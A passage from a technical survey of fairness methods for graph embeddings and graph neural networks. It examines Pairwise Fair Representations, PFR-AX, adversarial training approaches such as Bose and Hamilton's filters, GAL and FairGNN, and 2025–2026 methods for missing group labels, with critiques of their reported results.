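In the four-person example, each person could take any value. Lahoti and colleagues allow only linear maps of the features, $z_i=V^\top x_i$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per feature and one column per new dimension. With one person's features in each row of the matrix $X$, the columns of $V$ solve

$$X^\top\big((1-\alpha)L^X+\alpha L^F\big)X\,v=\lambda v$$

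Once PFR has learned $V$, it can compute a vector for a new person from their features alone, without anyone having to rank that person or judge who their equals are.

This restriction limits how well PFR can hide group membership. Suppose a1, a2, b1 and b2 asked for loans of 5, 4, 2 and 1 thousand euros, and the loan amount is the only feature. A linear map can only rescale these numbers, so a cut-off between b1 and a2 will separate the groups at any value of $\alpha$.

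If the data also include a column that is 1 for group a and 0 for group b, subtracting three times that column from the loan amount gives 2, 1, 2 and 1, which reflect only rank. PFR reaches this solution at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=1/2$, with all edge weights still at 1, the values are proportional to 1.7, 0.7, 2 and 1. A cut-off can then sort all four people correctly by rank, but at most three by group. The change from group to rank is gradual here, and it is possible only because PFR can use the group column, or a close proxy for it, to correct the loan amount.

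Lahoti and colleagues also change the constraint from $Z^\top Z=I$ to $V^\top V=I$. This fixes the length of the feature weights but not the spread of the resulting coordinates. Under this constraint, a feature that hardly varies between people adds almost nothing to the loss, so PFR may select it early even if it is useless for the task. If the new representation has as many dimensions as the original, $V$ only rotates or reflects the data, which removes no information. Lahoti and colleagues describe a kernel-based non-linear version but tested only the linear one.

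### Tests on admissions, neighbourhoods and re-arrests

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on three datasets, training a logistic regression on the new vectors for each. Besides AUC and group fairness, they measured consistency, which is 1 minus the weighted average difference in predictions between linked people. A useless model can easily score high on consistency. In one test, a competing method had the highest consistency because its classifier accepted almost everyone, but its AUC was only about 0.55.

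| Dataset | Records | Source of the fairness edges | Base rate, protected group | Base rate, others | Effect of PFR on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic admissions | 1,000 | Simulated judge | 0.48 | 0.51 | Rose |
| Crime and Communities | 1,993 | Residents' safety ratings | 0.86 | 0.35 | Fell slightly |
| COMPAS | 8,803 | Risk ranking within each group | 0.55 | 0.41 | Fell slightly |

The synthetic data imitate admission to graduate school in the United States. Each applicant has an academic score and a supplementary score, which covers things like admission tests and essays. Coaching and repeated tests raise the privileged group's supplementary scores by one standard deviation without making its members more likely to finish their degree. An applicant from the protected group therefore succeeds if the two scores add up to at least 0, while one from the privileged group needs a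 total of at least 1.

A classifier without access to group membership must apply the same rule to everyone, so it makes mistakes in both groups. The fairness edges link applicants with similar prospects across the groups, and PFR uses these edges to align the two groups. One rule then works for both, which is why AUC rose. This happens in the four-person example where the label follows rank.

The simulated judge made the test favourable to PFR. It consisted of two logistic regressions, one per group, and linked two applicants if their predicted chances of success were in the same quantile. The fairness graph therefore contained good information about the outcome. The competing methods received the same links as extra columns in the training data, but these columns were missing for the test applicants. PFR also needed few links, reaching an AUC of 95% with about 600 of the 360,000 possible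 pairs.

In Crime and Communities, the task is to predict which American neighbourhoods are violent, and the protected group is neighbourhoods without a white majority. Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' safety ratings, from one to five stars, for about 1,500 neighbourhoods and linked those with similar ratings. They warn that residents tend to think well of their own area, which may bias the graph in favour of African-American neighbourhoods. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the task is to predict re-arrest, and race is the protected attribute. The fairness edges link defendants whose risk scores from a commercial algorithm put them in the same quantile of their own group.

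In both real datasets, many fairness edges join people or places with different recorded outcomes. Pulling their representations together makes the outcome harder to predict, and overall AUC fell by a few percentage points as the fairness weight increased. AUC fell for the non-protected group but rose for the protected group. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that past discrimination may have distorted the recorded outcomes. If so, part of the drop in overall AUC would come from failing to reproduce that discrimination, but we can't tell from AUC how large that part is.

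When each group is ranked separately, some edges inevitably link people with different outcomes. On COMPAS, 55% of one group and 41% of the other were re-arrested. Even if the rankings predicted re-arrest perfectly, at least 14% of the linked pairs would have different outcomes, assuming quantiles of equal size.

Lahoti and colleagues report that PFR made both error rates and positive prediction rates nearly equal between groups on all three datasets. On the Crime data, both cannot be true of an accurate classifier. If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, the parity gap is

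$$\Delta_{DP}=(0.86-0.35)\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

A parity gap of 5 points would then mean that the classifier flags violent neighbourhoods only about 10 points more often than peaceful ones, which is little better than guessing. So either the classifier is poor or at least one of the two balances is less exact than reported. On COMPAS the base rates differ by only 14 points, so the conflict is much milder.

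The evidence that PFR makes groups less separable is more limited than the evidence on predictions. Lahoti and colleagues plotted a version of the synthetic data with three features, one of which was group membership. The two groups were far apart in the original data and well mixed after PFR, but they did not train a probe to predict the group from the new vectors.

A later test was less favourable to PFR. *iFlipper* (2022) introduced a method that changes training labels so that similar people more often share a label, and compared it with PFR on the Adult census data. At matched consistency scores, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 84.4% after label flipping and 82.6% after PFR. A random forest reached 85.1% and 80.8%, and a neural network 84.8% and 84.4%. The similarity graph in this test linked people with similar features, whatever their group, so the comparison is weak evidence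 of how well PFR mixes groups.

### PFR-AX: correcting the features and the edges

Applying PFR to the features of a graph's nodes leaves the edges as they were, and message passing can bring group information back through them. Merchant and Castillo therefore correct both. Their method, PFR-AX, changes the data before a GNN trains on it:

1. Scale all features to the same range and apply PFR to them.
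2. Compute a DeepWalk embedding of the original graph, with 128 numbers per node.
3. Apply PFR to this embedding, using the same fairness graph.
4. Build a new graph from the corrected embedding, and train the GNN on the new graph and the corrected features.

The PFR-X variant corrects only the features, and PFR-A corrects only the edges. None of the steps uses the labels, and any GNN can train on the result. But the developer needs to know every node's group to build the fairness graph.

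For the second step, Merchant and Castillo describe DeepWalk by a matrix formula, in which $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ the diagonal matrix of node degrees, $C$ the length of the walks, and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ and $b$ are constants:

$$U=\log\Big(\mathrm{vol}(G)\,\Big(\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}(D^{-1}A)^c\Big)D^{-1}\Big)-\log b$$

The entry for nodes $u$ and $v$ is large if a short random walk from $u$ reaches $v$ often for a node with $v$'s number of edges. In a homophilous graph, members of the same group therefore get similar vectors. PFR counteracts this by pulling together equally ranked people from different groups.

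The fourth step uses an algorithm called EmbeddingReverser. Let $\delta_u$ be the number of neighbours that node $u$ had in the original graph. The algorithm starts with no edges. For every node $u$, it lists the $\delta_u$ nodes closest to $u$ in the corrected embedding, then joins two nodes if each is on the other's list. It stops considering a node once that node has as many neighbours as it had originally. The process ends after a set number of rounds, or when the new graph has as many edges as the original.

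In the four-person example, suppose the original graph has the edges a1–a2 and b1–b2, so that everyone has one neighbour and homophily is 1. With $\alpha$ above $1/2$ and one dimension, a1 and b1 have the same corrected vector, and so do a2 and b2. EmbeddingReverser joins a1 to b1 and a2 to b2. Everyone still has one neighbour, but homophily is now 0. If a GNN averages each node with its neighbour, a1 and b1 get identical embeddings, as do a2 and b2, and no probe can tell the groups apart. With $\alpha$ below $1/2$, the algorithm returns the original graph.

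On real data the degrees match only roughly. A node on the edge of a dense cluster may have many cluster members on its list without being on theirs, because they have closer neighbours. Such a node loses edges, and the GNN then has less information about it.

Rebuilding a graph from an embedding also changes more than its group structure. *DeepWalking Backwards* (Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues, 2021) studied a different way of recovering graphs from embeddings made with a variant of DeepWalk. The recovered graphs often lost specific edges and had a different density of triangles, but their communities were preserved or became more pronounced. Some of PFR-A's effect on accuracy may therefore come from the rebuilding itself. Testing a graph rebuilt from the uncorrected embedding would separate the effect of rebuilding from that of the correction, but Merchant and Castillo's variants do not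 include this control.

Merchant and Castillo report AUC and both fairness gaps for all three variants. On their two friendship networks, PFR-A and PFR-X were more effective than PFR-AX. Like Lahoti and colleagues, they did not train probes, so they did not directly measure whether PFR-AX makes the groups less separable.

They also point out that GUIDE, a 2022 method for individual fairness in GNNs, used PFR as a baseline but set both of PFR's graphs to the network's own adjacency matrix. The fairness weight then has no effect, since $(1-\alpha)L+\alpha L=L$, and PFR only pulls neighbours together. In a homophilous network, this would tend to make the groups easier to separate. GUIDE's results for PFR therefore do not test the method as Lahoti and colleagues designed it.

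### What equal rank assumes about merit

The quantile graph rests on the assumption that the best tenth of one group is as deserving as the best tenth of the other. Kearns and colleagues used a similar idea in earlier work on selecting people from several populations. According to *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021), under their rule a person from one group is preferred to a person from another only if the first ranks higher within their own group than the second does within theirs. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that their COMPAS graph treats defendants of equal rank as similar whatever their true risk.

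Whether it is reasonable to link people who hold the same rank in different groups depends on what one believes about the differences in the data. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) sets out two positions. "We're all equal" means that the true quality of interest, which nobody can observe directly, has the same distribution in every group. "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded data reflect this quality accurately. Linked people are equally deserving if the first position holds and each group's ranking is correct, but if the second holds and the base rates differ, some links join people who are not equally deserving.

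*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that the choice of method must depend on this belief. If the records are accurate, only methods that treat similar individuals alike are fair, and equalising groups is unfair. But if the records are structurally biased, treating people with similar records alike carries the discrimination into the decisions. PFR looks like an individual method because it works on pairs of people, but with a quantile graph it equalises groups. A developer who uses it this way is assuming that "we're all equal", at least in the quality the ranking is meant to capture.

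The ranking also has to measure the right thing. Lahoti and colleagues had a risk score for every COMPAS defendant. Merchant and Castillo had no such scores and chose one column from each dataset instead:

| Dataset | Task | Ranking variable |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | Good or bad credit risk | Loan amount |
| Credit card clients | Default on payments | Largest bill in the last six months |
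| Pokec-z | Field of work | Spoken language |
| Penn94 | Graduation year | A feature labelled F6 |

The loan amount measures how much a client wants to borrow, not how likely they are to repay. It could still be a usable ranking if larger loans were consistently riskier, or consistently safer, in both groups. Either direction would work because reversing both rankings leaves the same people linked. But if the loan amount has little to do with repayment, the fairness edges join clients almost at random.

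In the lender example from the first section, 70% of men and 60% of women are creditworthy. If the ranking put all creditworthy applicants above all others within each group, 10% of the linked pairs would have different outcomes. If the ranking were unrelated to creditworthiness, 46% would, with a creditworthy man linked to a woman who isn't creditworthy in 28% of pairs and the reverse in 18%. PFR would still mix the groups in that case, but it would also mix good risks with bad ones.

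Ranking people by spoken language is harder to justify. If the variable records which language a user speaks, it has no natural order, so the quantiles depend on the arbitrary numbers the dataset assigns to each language. If it counts languages, it has an order, but equal rank is still weak evidence that two people work in the same field. For Penn94, it is also unclear what equal merit would mean, since graduation year doesn't measure merit. In such cases, the fairness graph is probably best understood as a way to mix the groups. A developer could compare it with random links between the groups to see whether the ranking adds anything.

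### Running time

Merchant and Castillo found that PFR was the slowest part of their method on large graphs. On Pokec-z, with about 67,000 nodes, it took 47 minutes on average, while EmbeddingReverser and GNN training each took less than 5 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues' training method took about 22 minutes. Merchant and Castillo attribute much of PFR's running time to finding eigenvectors, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. At that rate, a graph with ten times as many nodes would take a thousand times as long, or about 33 days.

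Lahoti and colleagues also give the cost of PFR as the cube of the number of people, but the linear version does not inherently need cubic time, because the matrix in its eigenvector problem has one row and column per feature. For a 128-dimensional DeepWalk embedding, the matrix is 128 by 128, however many nodes the graph has. Merchant and Castillo state the problem without the linear restriction, and solving that version requires the eigenvectors of a matrix with a row for every node.

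Timings from *iFlipper* also suggest that the linear version's running time grows more slowly than the cube of the number of records. PFR took 0.41 seconds on 3,700 training records from COMPAS and 15.6 seconds on 27,133 from the Adult data. The Adult run took 38 times as long with 7.3 times as many records, whereas cubic growth would have made it take about 390 times as long.

The fairness graph can also become very large. If Pokec-z had two equal groups and ten quantiles, the graph would contain about 112 million links, compared with 617,000 friendships in Merchant and Castillo's version of the network. Using more quantiles or only a sample of the links would reduce this number. In Lahoti and colleagues' experiments, PFR did only slightly worse when judgments were sparse. On the Crime data, consistency with the fairness graph was 68% with all the ratings and 59% with a tenth of them.

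More recent methods avoid the eigenvector problem by adding the same kind of penalty to the training of a GNN. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert \hat y_i-\hat y_j\rVert^2$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the known similarity of nodes $i$ and $j$, $\hat y_i$ is the GNN's output for node $i$, and $\lambda$ here is the weight of the penalty. The task loss takes over the role of the orthonormality constraint, because a model that gave everyone the same output would predict badly.

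FairExpand needs similarities for only some pairs. After each round of training, a second network predicts which other pairs are likely to be similar, and the method adds the most likely ones and some random pairs. The random pairs help it reach parts of the graph where no similarities are known. In tests on six graphs, Salganik and colleagues found that FairExpand improved individual fairness while keeping accuracy high.

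The penalty treats similar pairs the same whether or not they belong to the same group. If the similarities come from features that differ between the groups, most similar pairs will be within a group, and the penalty will pull members of the same group closer together, as the feature edges do in the four-person example at $\alpha=0$. To make the groups less separable, a developer would have to supply similarities that link people in different groups, as PFR's fairness graph does.

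## How does training against an adversary remove group information?

Pairwise Fair Representations requires someone to judge which people deserve equal treatment, but adversarial training requires only group labels. The adversary learns to predict these labels from the embeddings, while the encoder learns to produce embeddings that make the predictions less accurate. Bose and Hamilton brought the technique to graph embeddings in 2019.

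### One filter for each attribute

Bose and Hamilton consider a user who presses a button asking a film service to ignore their gender. That user expects the same recommendations regardless of their gender. The service scores each user against thousands of films, so making each score independent of gender separately is impractical. Bose and Hamilton therefore aim for an embedding that is independent of gender, so that every score computed from it is too.

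Different users may want the service to ignore different attributes. The method therefore has one filter per attribute, a small neural network $f_k$ that turns an embedding into another of the same length. If user $u$ wants the service to ignore the attributes in a set $S$, the service averages the outputs of the matching filters:

$$z_u=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k\big(\mathrm{ENC}(u)\big)$$

Each attribute also has its own adversary $D_k$, which gives a probability for each possible value of the attribute. The encoder and the filters minimise

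$$L = L_{\text{edge}}+\lambda\sum_{k\in S}\log D_k\big(z_u,a_u^k\big)$$

where $L_{\text{edge}}$ penalises bad predictions of ratings or links, $a_u^k$ is the user's true value of attribute $k$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the adversaries. The second term falls as the adversaries assign less probability to the truth. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random set $S$ that includes each attribute with probability one half.
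2. Update the encoder and the filters to reduce $L$, with the adversaries fixed.
3. Update the adversaries to predict the attributes better, with the encoder and the filters fixed.

Bose and Hamilton made five adversary updates for every encoder update. They found that the encoder otherwise got too weak a signal.

If the gender filter removed only gender and the age filter only age, the average of their outputs would still contain both at half strength, and a probe could scale them up again. The method can work because the adversaries train on that average. But the gender filter's output is the same whether or not the age filter is in use, so the simplest way for it to work both alone and in combination is to remove age as well. A user who asks the service to ignore only gender may then also lose recommendations suited to their age.

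### What the theorem guarantees

Bose and Hamilton's theorem covers a single attribute with two values. It assumes that the encoder and the adversary can represent any function they need, and that the adversary reaches its optimum against each version of the encoder. If the encoder is also optimal, the mutual information between the embedding and the attribute goes to zero as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

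Dai and Wang write out the central step for their own method, FairGNN. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the distributions of the embeddings in the two groups. The optimal adversary gives an embedding $z$ the probability $D^*(z)=p_1(z)/(p_1(z)+p_0(z))$ of belonging to group 1. Its average log-probabilities for the two groups then add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[\log D^*(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log(1-D^*(z))]=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,p_0)$$

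The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. An encoder that minimises this sum therefore makes the groups indistinguishable.

With a finite $\lambda$, training balances this term against the encoder's main task, and removing the last of the group information changes the term very little. Suppose the embedding is a single bit that is 1 for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A lender who approves everyone with a 1 has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points, yet $2\,\mathrm{JSD}$ is only 0.04, about 3% of its maximum of 1.39. This may be one reason Bose and Hamilton needed a large weight, setting $\lambda$ to 1,000 in most experiments.

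The theorem also does not guarantee that the embeddings remain useful. Bose and Hamilton point out that at infinite weight, an encoder can defeat the adversary by giving every user the same vector, which removes all information about the users, including gender.

### Films, facts and online communities

On MovieLens, a graph of users and film ratings, Bose and Hamilton trained the filters for gender, age and occupation together. For comparison, they trained a separate model against each adversary. They then trained new probes to recover all three attributes from each set of embeddings, measuring AUC for gender and accuracy for age and occupation.

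| Attribute | No adversary | Gender adversary only | Age adversary only | Occupation adversary only | All three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| Age | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| Occupation | 0.146 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.121 |

With all three filters, the gender probe did barely better than chance. The root-mean-square error of the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01, an increase of about 17%, although the paper's text gives the loss as roughly 10%.

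In the single-adversary models, training against age hid gender almost as well as training against gender did, and training against occupation hid age better than training against age did. Bose and Hamilton suggest that the attributes are correlated. Another possible explanation is that a heavily weighted adversary destroys information about users in general, whichever attribute it targets. Bose and Hamilton do not report the rating error of a model that gives every user the same embedding, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Such a model can still learn which films are popular, so if its error were also near 1.01, the filtered embeddings would contain little about individual taste.

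They did check the predictions. For each film, they took the difference between the average ratings predicted for men and for women, then averaged these differences over all films. The adversaries reduced this measure sharply, and the combined filters reduced it more than separate adversaries did. Identical embeddings for everyone would reduce it to zero, so a low value can't settle the question either.

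The second test used Freebase15k-237, a graph of facts about 14,940 people, places and other entities. It has no real protected attributes, so Bose and Hamilton used the three most common entity labels, such as "award nominee", as stand-ins. The task is to complete a missing fact by ranking the possible entities, and a lower mean rank for the correct answer means better performance.

| | No adversary | Separate adversaries | All three filters |
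|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC, label 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Probe AUC, label 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probe AUC, label 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean rank of correct answer | 285 | 320 | 542 |

The probes still recovered the labels easily, while the mean rank nearly doubled, probably because the attribute overlaps so much with the task. An adversary can remove an attribute with little loss of accuracy only if the task depends little on that attribute. Predicting who received a nomination for an award requires information about which entities are likely to receive nominations, and this is almost exactly what the label records. Gender is much less useful for predicting how many stars someone will give a film.

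On Reddit, the protected attributes were whether a user had commented in each of ten popular communities. Bose and Hamilton left a tenth of the 1,024 possible combinations out of training. The probes' average AUC was only 0.025 worse on these unseen combinations than on the others, so the filters also work in combinations they weren't trained on. However, training with separate adversaries hid the attributes better here, the opposite of the MovieLens result.

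### Adversaries inside graph neural networks

Bose and Hamilton's encoder for MovieLens stores one vector for each user and each film. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the same adversarial training to GNNs in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*. Their method, GAL, passes the embeddings to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the training signal sent back to the encoder, so the encoder's updates make the adversary's predictions worse. A variant replaces the adversary's classification loss with the Wasserstein distance between the groups' embeddings.

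They tested two GNN architectures, ChebNet and GraphSAGE, on MovieLens, and reran Bose and Hamilton's method. The GAL rows below report results for the Wasserstein variant.

| Method | Gender AUC | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| ChebNet, no adversary | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| ChebNet, moderate adversary | 0.605 | 0.872 |
| ChebNet, strong adversary | 0.526 | 1.258 |
| GraphSAGE, no adversary | 0.734 | 0.849 |
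| GraphSAGE, moderate adversary | 0.715 | 0.893 |
| GraphSAGE, strong adversary | 0.516 | 0.970 |
| Bose and Hamilton's method, rerun | 0.678 | 0.874 |

A moderate adversary made ChebNet's embeddings noticeably less revealing of group membership and increased error by about 2%. Bringing predictions of group membership close to chance increased error much more, by 14% for GraphSAGE and 48% for ChebNet. Bose and Hamilton's own result of 17% is consistent with these larger increases.

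The rerun of Bose and Hamilton's method had far more leakage and far less error than the original. Liao and colleagues write that the method has no setting to control the trade-off between the two, but Bose and Hamilton varied $\lambda$ and plotted its effect on both. The rerun is probably another point on the same trade-off curve, so it doesn't show that GAL is the better method.

Liao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any adversary, assuming that training finds the exact solution of the game. If $H$ is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains after seeing the embedding, measured in bits, every adversary is wrong with probability at least

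$$\frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}$$

This guarantee is weak. With two groups of equal size and embeddings that reveal nothing about group membership, $H$ is 1 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19%, although every adversary would be wrong half the time.

Message passing creates another leak because it carries a user's information into the neighbours' embeddings. An outsider may be able to infer the user's gender from those embeddings without seeing the user's own. On MovieLens, Liao and colleagues found that this worked better than chance when they trained without an adversary. Training against an adversary given the neighbours' embeddings reduced the leak, but at low adversary weights it protected those embeddings more than the user's own. A probe that uses only each person's own embedding can therefore miss part of what a published set of embeddings reveals.

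FairVGNN, by Wang and colleagues, masks input features before message passing, setting each masked feature to zero for every node. It learns the probability of masking each feature. In each round, it draws several random masks and runs the GNN on the masked features, and the adversary predicts the group from the resulting embeddings. FairVGNN then adjusts the masking probabilities to make those predictions less accurate. Because the adversary uses embeddings computed after message passing, it can expose features that become informative about the group only once they spread along the edges. FairVGNN also limits the size of the encoder's weights on features linked to the group.

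A simpler experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this design. They masked the four features most correlated with the protected attribute, including the attribute itself, and trained a GCN on the rest. On the German credit graph, the parity gap fell from 35.2% to 11.4% when they ranked features by their original correlations, and to 8.3% when they used the correlations after propagation. The AUC for credit risk fell from 74.1% to 73.8% and 72.8%, respectively. On the second credit graph, both rankings reduced the gap only from 12.9% to 12.0%. An adversarial method should at least beat this baseline, which uses no adversary.

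### Why the training is unstable

The encoder can raise the current adversary's error without hiding the group. Suppose each embedding is one number, +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary assigns 99% probability to the correct group. If the encoder moves everyone to 0, the adversary is at chance and the log-probability of the correct group is −0.69. If the encoder instead swaps the signs, the adversary assigns the correct group only 1% probability, and the log-probability is −4.6. The swap gives the encoder a lower loss but leaves the groups as separable as before. The adversary then reverses its rule, the encoder can swap the signs again, and the cycle can repeat. Frequent adversary updates help because they leave the encoder less time to exploit an outdated rule.

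A second problem remains even with an optimal adversary. Suppose all men have the embedding 0 and all women the embedding $\theta$. The total variation distance between the groups is 1 for every $\theta$ other than 0, so moving the groups closer doesn't improve the encoder's adversarial loss until they coincide. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the groups get closer. Liao and colleagues introduced their Wasserstein variant for this reason. On Cora, a citation graph, it gave more stable task performance and hid the attribute better than the standard version. But with GraphSAGE and a moderate adversary on MovieLens, it leaked more than the standard version (an AUC of 0.715 against 0.680) and had a higher rating error (0.893 against 0.866).

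Increasing the adversary's weight can also backfire. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, Liao and colleagues tried to hide each word's part of speech. The adversary's score fell from 0.822 to 0.607 when they raised the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, then rose to 0.705 at 1.5. The main-task score fell at both steps. On MovieLens, task performance varied more between runs once $\lambda$ exceeded 10.

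Dai and Wang saw the same reversal in FairGNN. As they raised the adversary's weight, the parity gap first shrank and then grew because, they suggested, it is hard to optimise the classifier against a very strong adversary. *FairSample* (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares accuracy and parity gap during training for FairGNN and three methods that penalise the gap directly. Those three settled within about 100 passes through the data, while FairGNN took longer and converged poorly on both measures. Cong, Shi and colleagues chose the direct penalty for their own method because it is stable.

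This instability makes a single reported result hard to trust. A developer who trains against an adversary needs to repeat the training with different random seeds and a range of weights, then train a new probe on the embeddings from each run.

### FairGNN: estimating the missing groups

All the methods described so far need to know people's groups, but many users of a social network do not state theirs. When Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on Pokec-z, they gave it the region of only 200 of the 67,797 users. FairGNN adds two parts to the GNN and its adversary.

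The first is an estimator, a separate GCN that learns from the users whose group is known and predicts the group of everyone else. Homophily makes this feasible, since most friends live in the same region. The adversary then trains on these estimates.

The second is a covariance penalty on the predictions, which Dai and Wang added because adversarial training is unstable. With $\hat{s}$ for the estimated group and $\hat{y}$ for the model's score, it is

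$$L_R=|\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{s},\hat{y})|$$

If a share $p$ of the nodes belongs to group 1 and the groups are known, this covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores. The penalty is therefore close to a direct penalty on the parity gap. The full objective combines the classification loss $L_C$, the estimator's loss $L_E$, this penalty and the adversary's log-likelihood $L_A$:

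$$\min_{\text{GNN, estimator}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_C+L_E+\alpha L_R+\beta L_A$$

The paper prints a minus sign before $L_A$, which contradicts its own definition of the game and would train the adversary to fail.

Dai and Wang reported these averages over five runs with a GCN as the classifier. Pokec-n is a second sample from the same social network.

| Graph | Model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
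|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | GCN | 70.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Pokec-z | FairGNN | 70.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Pokec-n | GCN | 70.5% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Pokec-n | FairGNN | 70.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Basketball players | GCN | 71.2% | 7.9% | 17.8% |
| Basketball players | FairGNN | 71.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Bose and Hamilton's method had an accuracy of 65.9% and a parity gap of 3.1% on Pokec-z. It does not use node features, which probably explains much of its lower accuracy. When Dai and Wang removed either the adversary or the covariance penalty from FairGNN, the parity gap became much larger but stayed well below that of an ordinary GNN.

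These results concern predictions. The covariance penalty can narrow the parity gap by changing only the final layer, which leaves the embeddings as separable as before. Dai and Wang did not train new probes on the embeddings, so their experiments don't show how much group information the adversary removed.

Cong and colleagues could not reproduce such small gaps on the basketball graph. In their runs, FairGNN had a parity gap of 11.7% with a GCN and 16.8% with a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. An ordinary GAT had a gap of 11.9%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the graph has only 403 players, the results varied widely between runs, and Cong and colleagues used more training labels. Still, the new results suggest the original figures depend heavily on the set-up.

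### Can an adversary work with wrong labels?

Dai and Wang prove that the estimates do not need to be accurate. Let $q_1$ be the share of true group 1 members among people whom the estimator puts in group 1, and $q_0$ their share among the people it puts in group 0. Suppose that within each true group, the estimate is independent of the embedding. The embeddings of each estimated group are then a mixture of the embeddings of the two true groups, and subtracting one mixture from the other gives

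$$p(z\mid\hat{s}=1)-p(z\mid\hat{s}=0)=(q_1-q_0)\big(p(z\mid s=1)-p(z\mid s=0)\big)$$

If the left side is zero and $q_1\neq q_0$, the true groups are indistinguishable too. If the left side is positive, the true separability is larger than the measured one by a factor of $1/|q_1-q_0|$. With $q_1=0.8$ and $q_0=0.2$, a total variation of 0.06 between the estimated groups means 0.10 between the true ones. This fits Dai and Wang's experiment, in which a weaker estimator, with an AUC of 0.69 instead of 0.80, made the final predictions slightly less fair.

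The independence assumption is harder to defend. Dai and Wang consider it generally true because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters, but both networks take the same features and edges as input. A man whose friends are mostly women may get both a wrong estimate and an unusual embedding, which would make the estimate and the embedding dependent.

When the assumption fails, an adversary trained on estimates can miss a large difference. Take 100 men and 100 women, with an estimator that is right about 80 of each, and an embedding that is a single digit:

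| True group | Estimated group | People | People with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 80 | 30 |
| Men | Women | 20 | 20 |
| Women | Men | 20 | 0 |
| Women | Women | 80 | 10 |

In each estimated group, 30 of 100 people have a 1, so the adversary can't use this value to tell the estimated groups apart. But 50% of the actual men and 10% of the actual women have a 1. A lender who approves people with a 1 would have a parity gap of 40 points.

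### Few or no group labels: work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods for missing labels drop the adversary. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairGLite, which keeps the estimator but replaces the minimax game with two fixed penalties on the embeddings. One is the maximum mean discrepancy between the estimated groups, and the other is the squared covariance between each coordinate and the group. Both penalties give more weight to people whose estimated group is more certain. A further term trains the embeddings to predict the graph's edges, so that they keep information about its structure.

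The experiments hid the group of 40% of the training and validation nodes.

| Graph | GCN: accuracy, parity gap | FairGNN: accuracy, parity gap | FairGLite: accuracy, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients | 78.1%, 11.7% | 68.7%, 12.3% | 74.3%, 3.5% |
| Pokec-z | 69.9%, 7.5% | 68.9%, 3.8% | 67.1%, 3.1% |
| Pokec-n | 68.9%, 8.4% | 67.5%, 3.6% | 68.9%, 2.3% |
| Basketball players | 66.8%, 6.3% | 65.8%, 3.6% | 72.3%, 3.2% |

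On the credit graph, FairGNN lost more than nine points of accuracy and still had a larger parity gap than the GCN. On the other graphs, the differences in parity gap between FairGNN and FairGLite were smaller than the variation between runs.

The test was also an easy one for missing labels. With 60% of the group labels known, an estimator has far more to learn from than the 200 users in Dai and Wang's experiment. FairGLite is motivated partly by the concern that disadvantaged people may be less willing to disclose their group, but the experiments hid labels at random. If mostly one group withholds its labels, the estimator learns from an unrepresentative sample and may be overconfident about the people the method should protect.

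Wrong estimates can be worse than doing nothing. In *Grad2Fair*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Fairwos, which derives substitute attributes from the data and enforces fairness for them. On Pokec-z with a GCN, its parity gap was 8.7%, compared with 8.2% for the unmodified GCN, and its equal opportunity gap was 8.5%, compared with 6.5%. The difference in parity is well within the variation between runs, but Fairwos clearly improved neither measure.

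Their own method, Grad2Fair, uses neither group labels nor estimates. It relies on the idea that a biased model makes different kinds of mistakes in different groups:

1. Train a first model mainly on the nodes it is already confident about, which exaggerates its biases.
2. Find the training nodes that this model misclassifies, and measure how strongly the loss for each one reacts to small changes in its features.
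3. Train a new model that gives the misclassified nodes extra weight, with the most weight on those that react most strongly.

With a GCN on the credit graph, the average parity gap fell from 11.9% to 4.7% and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, but the gap's standard deviation was 4.6 points. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8% to 0.9% and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. Zhu and colleagues found that leaving out the first step improved fairness in most cases. They left it out for both of these graphs, so the benefit here comes from reweighting a normally trained model's mistakes.

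Mistakes are not always linked to groups. On the German credit graph, the two groups' misclassified nodes reacted in clearly different ways, but on Pokec-z the two distributions of reaction size overlapped completely, so the size of a node's reaction revealed little about its region.

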